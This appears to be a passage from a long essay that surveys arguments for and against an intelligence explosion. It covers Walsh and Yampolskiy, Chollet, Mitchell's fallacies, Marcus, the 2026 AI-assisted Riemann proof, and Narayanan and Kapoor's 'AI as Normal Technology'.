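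People who agree that AI will improve itself can therefore disagree completely about what follows, and their dispute about speed is largely about r. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky asks the same question in economic terms, as what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in itself, and he treats it as an open problem. Early evidence may not settle the question, because after one year the highest figure in the table is only 14 percent above the lowest, a difference that an imprecise measure of ability could easily hide.

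With r = 1.5, the equation gives an ability of 1,600 at 3.9 years and 160,000 at 3.99, shortly before the value becomes infinite. Well before those points, a real AI would run short of chips, electricity or time to test its ideas, and the equation would no longer describe it. The useful prediction is that growth would keep accelerating until some limit outside the model took hold. Chalmers doubts that this limit lies near human intelligence, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the ceiling.

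*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence "explodes" can also depend on how it is measured. This is right for r = 1, but with r = 1.5, intelligence still becomes infinite at four years, even on a logarithmic scale.

### Objections in principle

Toby Walsh, whose book Dubhashi reviewed, predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass people in 30 or 40 years. He doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow and gives six arguments against it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy responds to each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

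Diminishing returns are the most direct challenge to the proportionality thesis. Walsh observes that AI methods usually bring easy gains first and then stall. He notes that if each generation improves by half as much as the one before, ability never exceeds double its starting level. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... His mathematics is correct, but that series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. His example shows that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect an explosion.

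Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. The neural networks of 2016 had learned to recognise speech without improving their own learning methods, and people find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. Yampolskiy considers this probably the best of the six objections. He replies that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research, so it would find whatever improvements exist, but this doesn't establish how many there are. Walsh's example is also dated, because today's systems, unlike those speech recognisers, contribute to AI research by writing and testing the software that developers use to build their successors. People can now measure how much this speeds up progress.

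Another of his objections borrows Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog. He argues that a dog that thinks a thousand times faster is still unlikely to play chess, so speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game. This reply is weak, but the explosion argument is about a system that can already do AI research, and a thousandfold increase in speed would plainly help such a system.

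Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is just one region on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. Chalmers agrees that self-improvement could in principle begin below the human level. Self-improvement depends on the ability to design better AI, which a machine might acquire well before or well after it matches people at everything else. There is still a threshold, but it is harder to locate.

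His last two objections are that physics limits any machine and that some mathematical problems have no general method of solution. Yampolskiy accepts both points but replies that a machine could far surpass people without approaching the physical limits or solving those problems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise finds Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive". They give some reason to doubt that r stays above 1, but they don't prove that it cannot.

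François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, criticised the idea of intelligence behind the intelligence explosion argument in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". In the essay's summary, as quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that general intelligence does not exist and that a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He argues that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do, and that most human intelligence lies in civilisation. According to the news site Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep growing, but only at a linear pace, as he thinks science does.

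Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their environment. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of how humans look to chimpanzees. He also noted that AI had recently improved impressively fast at Go without redesigning itself.

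Chollet's point about culture is less of an obstacle for machines than for a single human genius. AI systems learn from what civilisation has written down, and Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that pool what they have learned once an hour. The comparison with science is more troubling for the futurists, because it recalls Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. If science has needed enormous growth in the number of scientists just to keep discoveries coming at a steady pace, r may be low. This isn't conclusive, though, because science has never been able to improve scientists' brains the way AI research improves AI.

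Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" does not refer to a point on a single scale. Chalmers had already revised his argument to avoid this problem. The revised version needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as doing science, that improves along with it. An explosion in programming ability might greatly improve science without increasing wisdom. Kelly's objection is therefore a good reason to ask which abilities would improve together, a question Chalmers also considers open.

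### Bottlenecks in experiments and computing power

Kelly also objects that thinking alone does not produce discoveries. *Superintelligence 6* mentions an earlier version of this objection, that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it absurd to suppose that AI could go from clearly below human ability to clearly above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on that timescale. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers days or weeks plausible, partly because nobody has established a minimum time, though that is a poor reason to expect the minimum to be short.

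Simple arithmetic supports the critics here. If AI performs 90 percent of a research project instantly, and the remaining 10 percent takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times faster. The speedup is smaller while AI does little of the work. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, they save only 0.05 percent of it, and Google's next improvement arrives hardly any sooner.

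AI research has an advantage over biology because its experiments run on computers and do not have to wait for cells to grow. But large experiments need many chips, often for weeks. A company that suddenly gained a million artificial researchers would not gain a million times as many chips, so most of the researchers would have to wait for chips to become available. New chip factories normally take several years to build.

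The futurists' best reply is that better researchers waste less computing power. They can choose more informative experiments, learn more from small ones and write more efficient programs. Nobody knows how much this can speed up progress before the shortage of chips limits it. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against a takeoff in days, but a much weaker one against a takeoff over a year or two, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

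### From argument to calendar

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known recent version of the argument, and it includes a timetable. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The five authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and popular blogger Scott Alexander, drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

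The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that order food and fill in spreadsheets, while less visible systems begin to change programming and research. OpenBrain then trains Agent-1 with about 200 times the computation behind GPT-4, and in early 2026 uses it to speed up its own research. From there, each stage supplies the labour for the next:

- **March 2027:** a superhuman coder, which does the work of the company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.
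- **August 2027:** a superhuman AI researcher, so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.
- **November 2027:** a superintelligent AI researcher, far better at the job than any person.
- **December 2027:** superintelligence in general.

AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down. It gives 2027 as the single most likely year, but the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. The accuracy of its early predictions is a separate question from whether its reasoning holds.

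The gaps between the stages shrink from five months to three months to one month, as they would in the toy model with r above 1, although nobody knows whether the stages are equal steps in ability. Automated coding comes first because programs are quick to write and test, but a superhuman coder still needs good ideas and enough chips to try them on. Someone could accept the date for the first stage and still expect the remaining stages to take decades.

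## The sceptics' case that machines lack general understanding

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after a machine that writes excellent code. An older school of sceptics doubts that building such a machine is progress towards superintelligence. They think AI can master one task after another without coming closer to general intelligence, because human skill rests on an understanding of the world that machines lack.

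Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. The AI of his day ran on facts and rules that programmers wrote down. Dreyfus thought this could never produce everyday competence, because a rule does not settle when to apply it. One rule, for example, is that drivers should keep a safe distance from the car in front. What counts as safe depends on the speed, the rain and the traffic. A programmer can add a second rule for applying the first, but the second needs a third, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because at some point they stop following rules and see what the situation calls for.

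Facts raise the same problem, because a program with a million of them has to work out which ones matter, and for that it needs more facts. A diner in a restaurant ignores the colour of the waiter's socks but notices the smell of smoke. Dreyfus, who drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought people can tell what matters because they have bodies, needs and habits formed in the world they act in. He saw this skill as know-how, like riding a bicycle, which no list of statements can replace.

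Dreyfus was right about the limits of programs built on explicit rules. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems", which applied rules collected from human specialists. These programs failed in unfamiliar situations because, as Mitchell recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the specialists relied on common sense that they did not know they were using. The claim in the title of Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Can't Do*, has held up much less well. Modern neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by people, which is closer to Dreyfus's own account of how people acquire skills than to the programs he attacked. In the 1992 edition he accepted that networks avoid the regress of needing rules for applying rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human bodies and needs. Most later versions of the sceptical argument are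 also about generalisation.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell wrote her 2021 paper to explain why AI keeps alternating between optimistic "springs" and "winters" of scarce funding. She opens with the example of self-driving cars, which several carmakers had aimed to deliver by 2020. In 2019, Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. Mitchell blames such mistaken predictions on four fallacies.

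The first fallacy is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, admirers called it the first step of an AI revolution. Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

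Deep Blue fits the description, since its methods led to little besides better chess. But Mitchell also lists the claim that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was a step towards general intelligence, and that claim now looks right. Developers extended GPT-3's methods to build models that write software and prove theorems. Even at the time, GPT-3 was visibly different from Deep Blue because it would attempt almost any task that a user could put into words, though often badly. Mitchell's first fallacy is a good reason to ask how many tasks an advance applies to, but it does not justify dismissing every advance.

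In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line from narrow to general intelligence. They expect AI to have a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If they are right, nobody can say in general how far AI has come, and the claim that it has not come very far is as doubtful as the claim that it is nearly there.

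Mitchell's second fallacy is the belief that the same tasks are easy or hard for people and machines. Hans Moravec, who made the early estimate of the brain's computing speed, observed that computers reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but that it is "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He explained this "paradox" by arguing that the parts of the brain that sense and move evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent addition. People find seeing and walking easy because they are so good at them. Researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children can play, is much harder for a machine.

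Moravec's paradox still holds in part. In November 2026, the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a general-purpose language model, but the model is far more reliable on many problems that most adults could not begin to solve.

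However, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that are hardest for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. Machines probably learned conversation before physical skills because the internet holds an enormous amount of written conversation and very little information about how muscles move. If so, the paradox depends as much on which skills have been recorded as on evolution, and robots could improve quickly once companies have collected enough data.

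The third fallacy Mitchell describes is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. McDermott complained that a programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. He suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When models beat people on a set of questions labelled "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

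Such tests often leave room for shortcuts, patterns in the data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. In her 2019 book, Mitchell describes a network that one of her students trained to recognise photographs containing animals. It had learned to detect blurred backgrounds, which appear when photographers focus on the animal. Her August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine included the cautionary tale of Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching his questioners for unconscious signs that he should stop tapping his hoof.

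No result can refute a warning about words, but the warning matters much more when a test stands in for some wider ability, such as reading, than when people want the output itself. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof without deciding whether the machine that produced it understands number theory.

The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell criticises calculations like Moravec's and Kurzweil's, which start from the brain's computing power. Geoffrey Hinton once said that neural networks were still a few orders of magnitude smaller than the brain, but that "the hardware people will fix that". Against this view, Mitchell cites research on "embodied cognition". Neuroscientists have found close links between the brain structures people use to think and those they use to sense and move, and linguists have found bodily metaphors throughout the language of abstract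 ideas.

This evidence is about human minds and doesn't show that every mind needs a body. Language models now do advanced mathematics without one. Mitchell herself has become more cautious, telling Riley in March 2026 that she was "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, although she thinks having one makes learning more efficient. That weaker claim is plausible, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model.

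### Common sense and the barrier of meaning

Mitchell's 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, gives a fuller account of what she thinks machines lack. She borrows a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered when AI would crash "the barrier of meaning". On her account, infants already expect objects to persist and to fall, and other people to have goals. People build on this core knowledge to form mental models. They can use these models to imagine what will happen next, and they extend them to new situations by abstraction and analogy. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because a child may follow it, even if the driver has never seen this happen.

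Mitchell discusses a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't settle the meaning, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests. While Mitchell was writing, the best programs did only moderately better than guessing. By the end of 2019, the year her book came out, language models were getting more than 90 percent of such questions right. Marcus later co-wrote "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", which accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense.

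Futurists call this moving the goalposts. Sceptics can fairly reply that a test is only one piece of evidence, and that some tests turn out to be bad. But they chose this test because they thought a machine could not pass it without common sense, so their case is weaker now that a machine has passed. It will weaken further if machines keep passing the tests that sceptics choose.

Mitchell has responded by designing tests that are harder to pass by a shortcut. She and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol gave people and OpenAI's models puzzles such as "if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to?" They then asked similar questions using a reordered alphabet. People still did well, but the models did much worse, which suggests that the models had relied partly on their familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. Mitchell told Science News, in *Why large language models aren’t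 headed toward humanlike understanding*, that people are remarkable because "we can abstract our concepts to new situations via analogy and metaphor". The experiment is still a good example of how to detect a shortcut, but it is poor evidence about current AI because the models it tested are now several generations old.

Her recent claims are more modest. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) describes AI tools that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly at others that look similar. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at something close to it, so an employer can learn a fair amount from a good exam result, but the same inference is unsafe with AI. She cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who is not a sceptic about superintelligence, as saying in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The abstract of her NeurIPS keynote that December,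 *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, similarly contrasts AI's superhuman scores on many tests of humanlike abilities with its unhumanlike failures at real tasks that need the same abilities.

In 2019 Mitchell argued that machines lacked common sense. By 2026 the argument was mainly that their abilities are uneven and that researchers measure them badly. One paper that Mitchell lists as forthcoming is about distinguishing "performance from competence", or what a system gets right from what it can reliably do. The newer claim is easier to defend but gives less reason to expect that AI will stop improving.

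### Outside the training data

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, offers an explanation for the unevenness. In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), he argued that neural networks are good at handling cases that lie among their training examples (interpolation) but unreliable on cases outside that range (extrapolation).

Marcus has used one simple illustration since the 1990s. A researcher trains a small network to copy binary numbers but shows it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network answers 1110, while a person who has seen the same examples answers 1111. In this kind of network, each digit of the output has its own set of connections. Those for the last digit have only had to produce 0, and they gain nothing from what the network has learned about the other digits. The person has learned a rule, "the output is the same as the input", that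 applies to any number. Marcus concluded that AI would need to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older programs.

In March 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He warned that the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, and that predicting words better was not the same as understanding them. The title was wrong about the near future, since OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable model, a year later.

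The argument about extrapolation is better than that title, but it is hard to test on models trained on much of the internet, because a question that looks new may closely resemble one in the training data. François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, designed a series of tests to avoid this problem. In each puzzle of the first test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorisation is of little use.

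The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small game-like worlds without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup in November, and 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

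This rules out the strongest version of Marcus's argument, that neural networks can cope only with close variations on what they have already seen. The same results give some support to a weaker version. The models that scored under 1 percent in March could already write complex software, but that skill carried over very poorly to simple games they had not seen before. Developers then had eight months to prepare for a known kind of test. The 30-point difference between the two setups also shows how much a model's score can depend on how engineers connect it to the game, whereas a human player needs no such help.

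Models therefore still seem to do worse than people when they first encounter a new kind of task. How much this matters depends on how quickly developers can close each gap once they find it. General intelligence would be very distant if each gap took a decade to close, but in this case developers closed most of it in less than a year.

### Inference to the best explanation

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, bases his scepticism on logic. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he uses a distinction from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce between three kinds of inference. Deduction derives what must follow from given premises. Induction generalises from many examples. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, starts from a puzzling fact and guesses at a cause. Peirce described its form roughly as follows:

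1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This is invalid as deduction, because the street may be wet from rain or from a burst pipe. To choose between the explanations, a person uses general knowledge and a sense of what is relevant, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, which is Dreyfus's problem in another form. Larson argues that early AI automated deduction, that machine learning automates induction, and that abduction cannot be reduced to either. Since nobody has a theory of how to program abduction, he sees no path from existing methods to general intelligence. The "myth" of his title is that a machine with general intelligence is inevitable, though he doesn't claim that one is impossible.

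AI systems can now do much of what Larson thought was out of reach, whatever goes on inside them. A programmer who traces a crash to its cause is inferring the best explanation, and AI systems do this every day. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to guess at hidden rules from what happens on the screen. Larson's premise is still correct, because nobody has a general theory of how a network arrives at a good hypothesis, but he was wrong to assume that engineers needed one. Allen and Greaves had made a similar mistake about understanding the brain.

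A narrower version of Larson's argument is still unresolved. Finding a bug means choosing among familiar kinds of cause, while Charles Darwin had to think of a new kind. A deep new explanation in biology or physics would be a better test of abduction than any proof, partly because no computer could check it.

### Understanding that no test can reveal

Some sceptics would not be persuaded even by that, because they hold that a machine could give all the right answers and still understand nothing. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents the opposite argument, that existing language models already have general intelligence. The argument's proponents point out that people credit one another with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

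People can rely on weak evidence about one another because a person who has one ability usually has related ones. Mitchell argues that this is not true of AI, so it is fair to demand broader evidence from a machine, and researchers can collect it. But if a sceptic accepts that a machine can do everything a person can and still denies that it understands, no experiment will settle the matter. The disagreement is then about consciousness or the meaning of "understand", and it makes no difference to what the machine can do.

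An episode from July 2026 shows how the two questions get mixed up. An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem in algebra. It found the counterexample on a Sunday afternoon, and others had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) mocks the model, Claude, for stating afterwards that the conjecture was still open. It then calls Claude "an inanimate tool in the hand of a mathematician", like a piece of chalk. Claude's mistake about its own result is odd, and no human mathematician would make it. But the comparison with chalk leaves out Claude's discovery of the counterexample, which is what needs explaining.

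### What the Riemann proof shows

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof that he had produced with Claude. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

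Marcus (2026) responded on 22 November in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks that many people have misread it. He first argues that AI did not do it alone. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knows AI well, guided the work over months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have managed without him. He argues that if AGI had arrived, the work would not have needed a human guide.

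He also stresses how much the work depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community took years to write. Medicine and business have nothing like this, and answers there are much harder to verify. The work reminds Marcus of Deep Blue, which used brute force brilliantly for one special purpose and changed little else.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who once wrote that the singularity was far away, sees the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as part of a rapid series of AI results, not as the special case Marcus sees. The month before, AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, which already had most of the consequences that matter in number theory. In the title of his post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), he makes fun of a dismissive nickname for language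 models. He wrote before the proof had been fully checked, and bet that it would stand because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction. He expects mathematicians to take years to understand it, since they "move only at biological speeds".

Marcus is right that guidance mattered, and Alpöge's own account confirms it. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he saw how to combine two quite different ideas and guided Claude to the right setting for them. But he adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and credits it with a crucial step that he expects to astonish other mathematicians, so Claude did much more than carry out its user's plan.

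Claude had less help in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. In the summer, Anthropic staff asked an internal version to "take a real stab" at it, Channel Insider reports in *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. It failed, but it raised the share of the zeros known to lie where Riemann expected, from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of the request and did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Claude could evidently make a substantial discovery from a vague instruction, but this doesn't show that it could have completed the proof alone.

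The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of Marcus's post. Deep Blue could only play chess, but Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software, summarise documents and plan holidays. Lean also doesn't help Claude in the way that special-purpose hardware helped Deep Blue, because it can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone or something still has to find the proof. But Marcus can claim some credit for his old advice to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, because Lean is a symbolic program and the project relied on it.

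He also notes that the proof runs to 250,000 pages and that nobody has yet drawn a general lesson from it. Someone may still do so. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

Marcus's point about verification is much stronger. A model can practise on mathematical problems millions of times because a computer can mark each attempt, but nobody can mark legal advice or friendship that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI. He compares the result to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

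Marcus and Yudkowsky therefore agree about where AI is strongest but disagree about how much of the world is like mathematics. Kai Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus would be right that such a machine fell well short of AGI. But much of AI research is easy to test, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. A machine that was superhuman only at tasks a computer can check might still do much of the work of building its successor.

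## The sceptics' case that powerful technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that even a machine that could build its own successors might take decades to change how hospitals, courts and factories work. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, was published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. Dreyfus, Mitchell and Marcus base their scepticism on what machines lack, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, perhaps quickly. But they argue that a technology does good or harm when people use it, and that people take up new technologies slowly.

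The word "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* has caused a lot of confusion. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and uses the word to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) admits that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but says it would not have conveyed this contrast. The phrase is also meant in three ways: as a description of today's AI, as a prediction, and as advice on how to treat it. This makes the essay harder to test, because some of its predictions, such as people keeping AI under close supervision, depend on companies and governments taking the advice.

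### Speed limits at four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of methods from the building of products, the decision to use them, and the changes in organisations and laws that make the use worthwhile. The law-review site Jotwell illustrates this with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is a product, and the technology has spread only once law firms use the tool en masse. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles:

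| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a model to a real task |
| Early adoption | People who build simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

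The obstacle to better methods is the least convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they cite an analysis of more than a billion citations that found new ideas have the most difficulty catching on in the fields with the most papers. Yet AI has improved very fast despite any crowding. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it does not depend on this obstacle.

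The sceptics' case about products is stronger. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers needed more than two decades because they could put a car on harder roads only after it had proved safe enough on easier ones.

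Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors very many false alarms. Even where little can go wrong, people take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

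Institutions can be even slower. Air traffic controllers rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to modernise is enormously expensive.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow adoption also holds back invention, because developers can improve many products only by watching people use them. If these stages merely followed one another, faster invention would bring them all forward. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, identifies this need to learn from users as the main contrast with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory.

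### What delayed the electric factory

The essay's main precedent is the slow electrification of factories. A steam engine turned a central driveshaft, so the machines had to stand close to it. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that owners gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then spread the machines out along a production line, let in light and air, and run each machine only when needed.

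Electric lighting and motors did not reach 50% adoption until the 1920s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economist Paul David, who blamed the delay largely on existing factories. They had been designed for water and steam power but still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable.

David's point about replacing physical equipment applies poorly to AI, since an insurance company has no driveshaft to remove and can start using a new model in an afternoon. His point about layout is more relevant, because a company that lets AI draft its reports, but has the same five people check, sign and circulate them as before, resembles the owner who changed the engine and kept the shaft. The precedent is a good reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't help much in estimating whether the delay will last five years or forty.

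*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to comparing AI with inventions such as electricity, because those gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, while AI can do some of the thinking. It also argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions, not the technology they are adopting, and that smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years, are closer parallels. These are good objections to predicting AI's spread from electricity's, but they don't remove the obstacles to adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor also document for AI itself.

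### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are almost genetically identical to their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI adds to those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and people using AI. Even a clever system's power is also limited by its access to money, machinery and other computers, which people can restrict.

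The sceptics concede that machines far outperform people at tasks such as chess, where rapid calculation decides the result, but they doubt that many important tasks are like this. Some events are so unpredictable that even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong about them. The sceptics expect AI to do little better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

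The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit on accuracy should lie at the human level. Forecasting has improved greatly since the 1980s, so anyone who had declared a limit earlier would have been wrong. Researchers first learned to identify the best forecasters and then found better ways to combine their judgments.

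Chess is also a problem for the comparison with people who use AI. For years, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* dates the end of that advantage to about 2013. After that, the human partner could do no better than accept the machine's moves. If the same happened in medicine, AI still could not beat doctors who used AI, but the doctors would be contributing nothing. The distinction between capability and power survives this objection, since even a brilliant medical AI cannot run a drug trial without patients, staff and permission. However, people will have more reason to grant AI access as it becomes more useful.

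Narayanan and Kapoor still think AI could automate most mental tasks in the long run, as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones. They expect people to spend a growing share of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They consider their expectations about jobs fairly aggressive compared with those of economists who study the subject.

Narayanan's favourite example of the danger in predicting such changes is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan adds that this does not seem to be because anyone has found an ability at which radiologists beat AI, so perhaps a job is more than a set of tasks. Radiology is heavily regulated, though, and web designers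 or translators may not have the same protection.

### Fast adopters and machines that do the adopting

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis program had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, whereas doctors who wanted help from ChatGPT could just open it. People can instruct a language model in ordinary words, so a lawyer can consult one much as she would a paralegal, often without telling her firm.

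The two camps cite very different figures for how many doctors use chatbots in clinical work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap probably comes from different questions or different samples of doctors.

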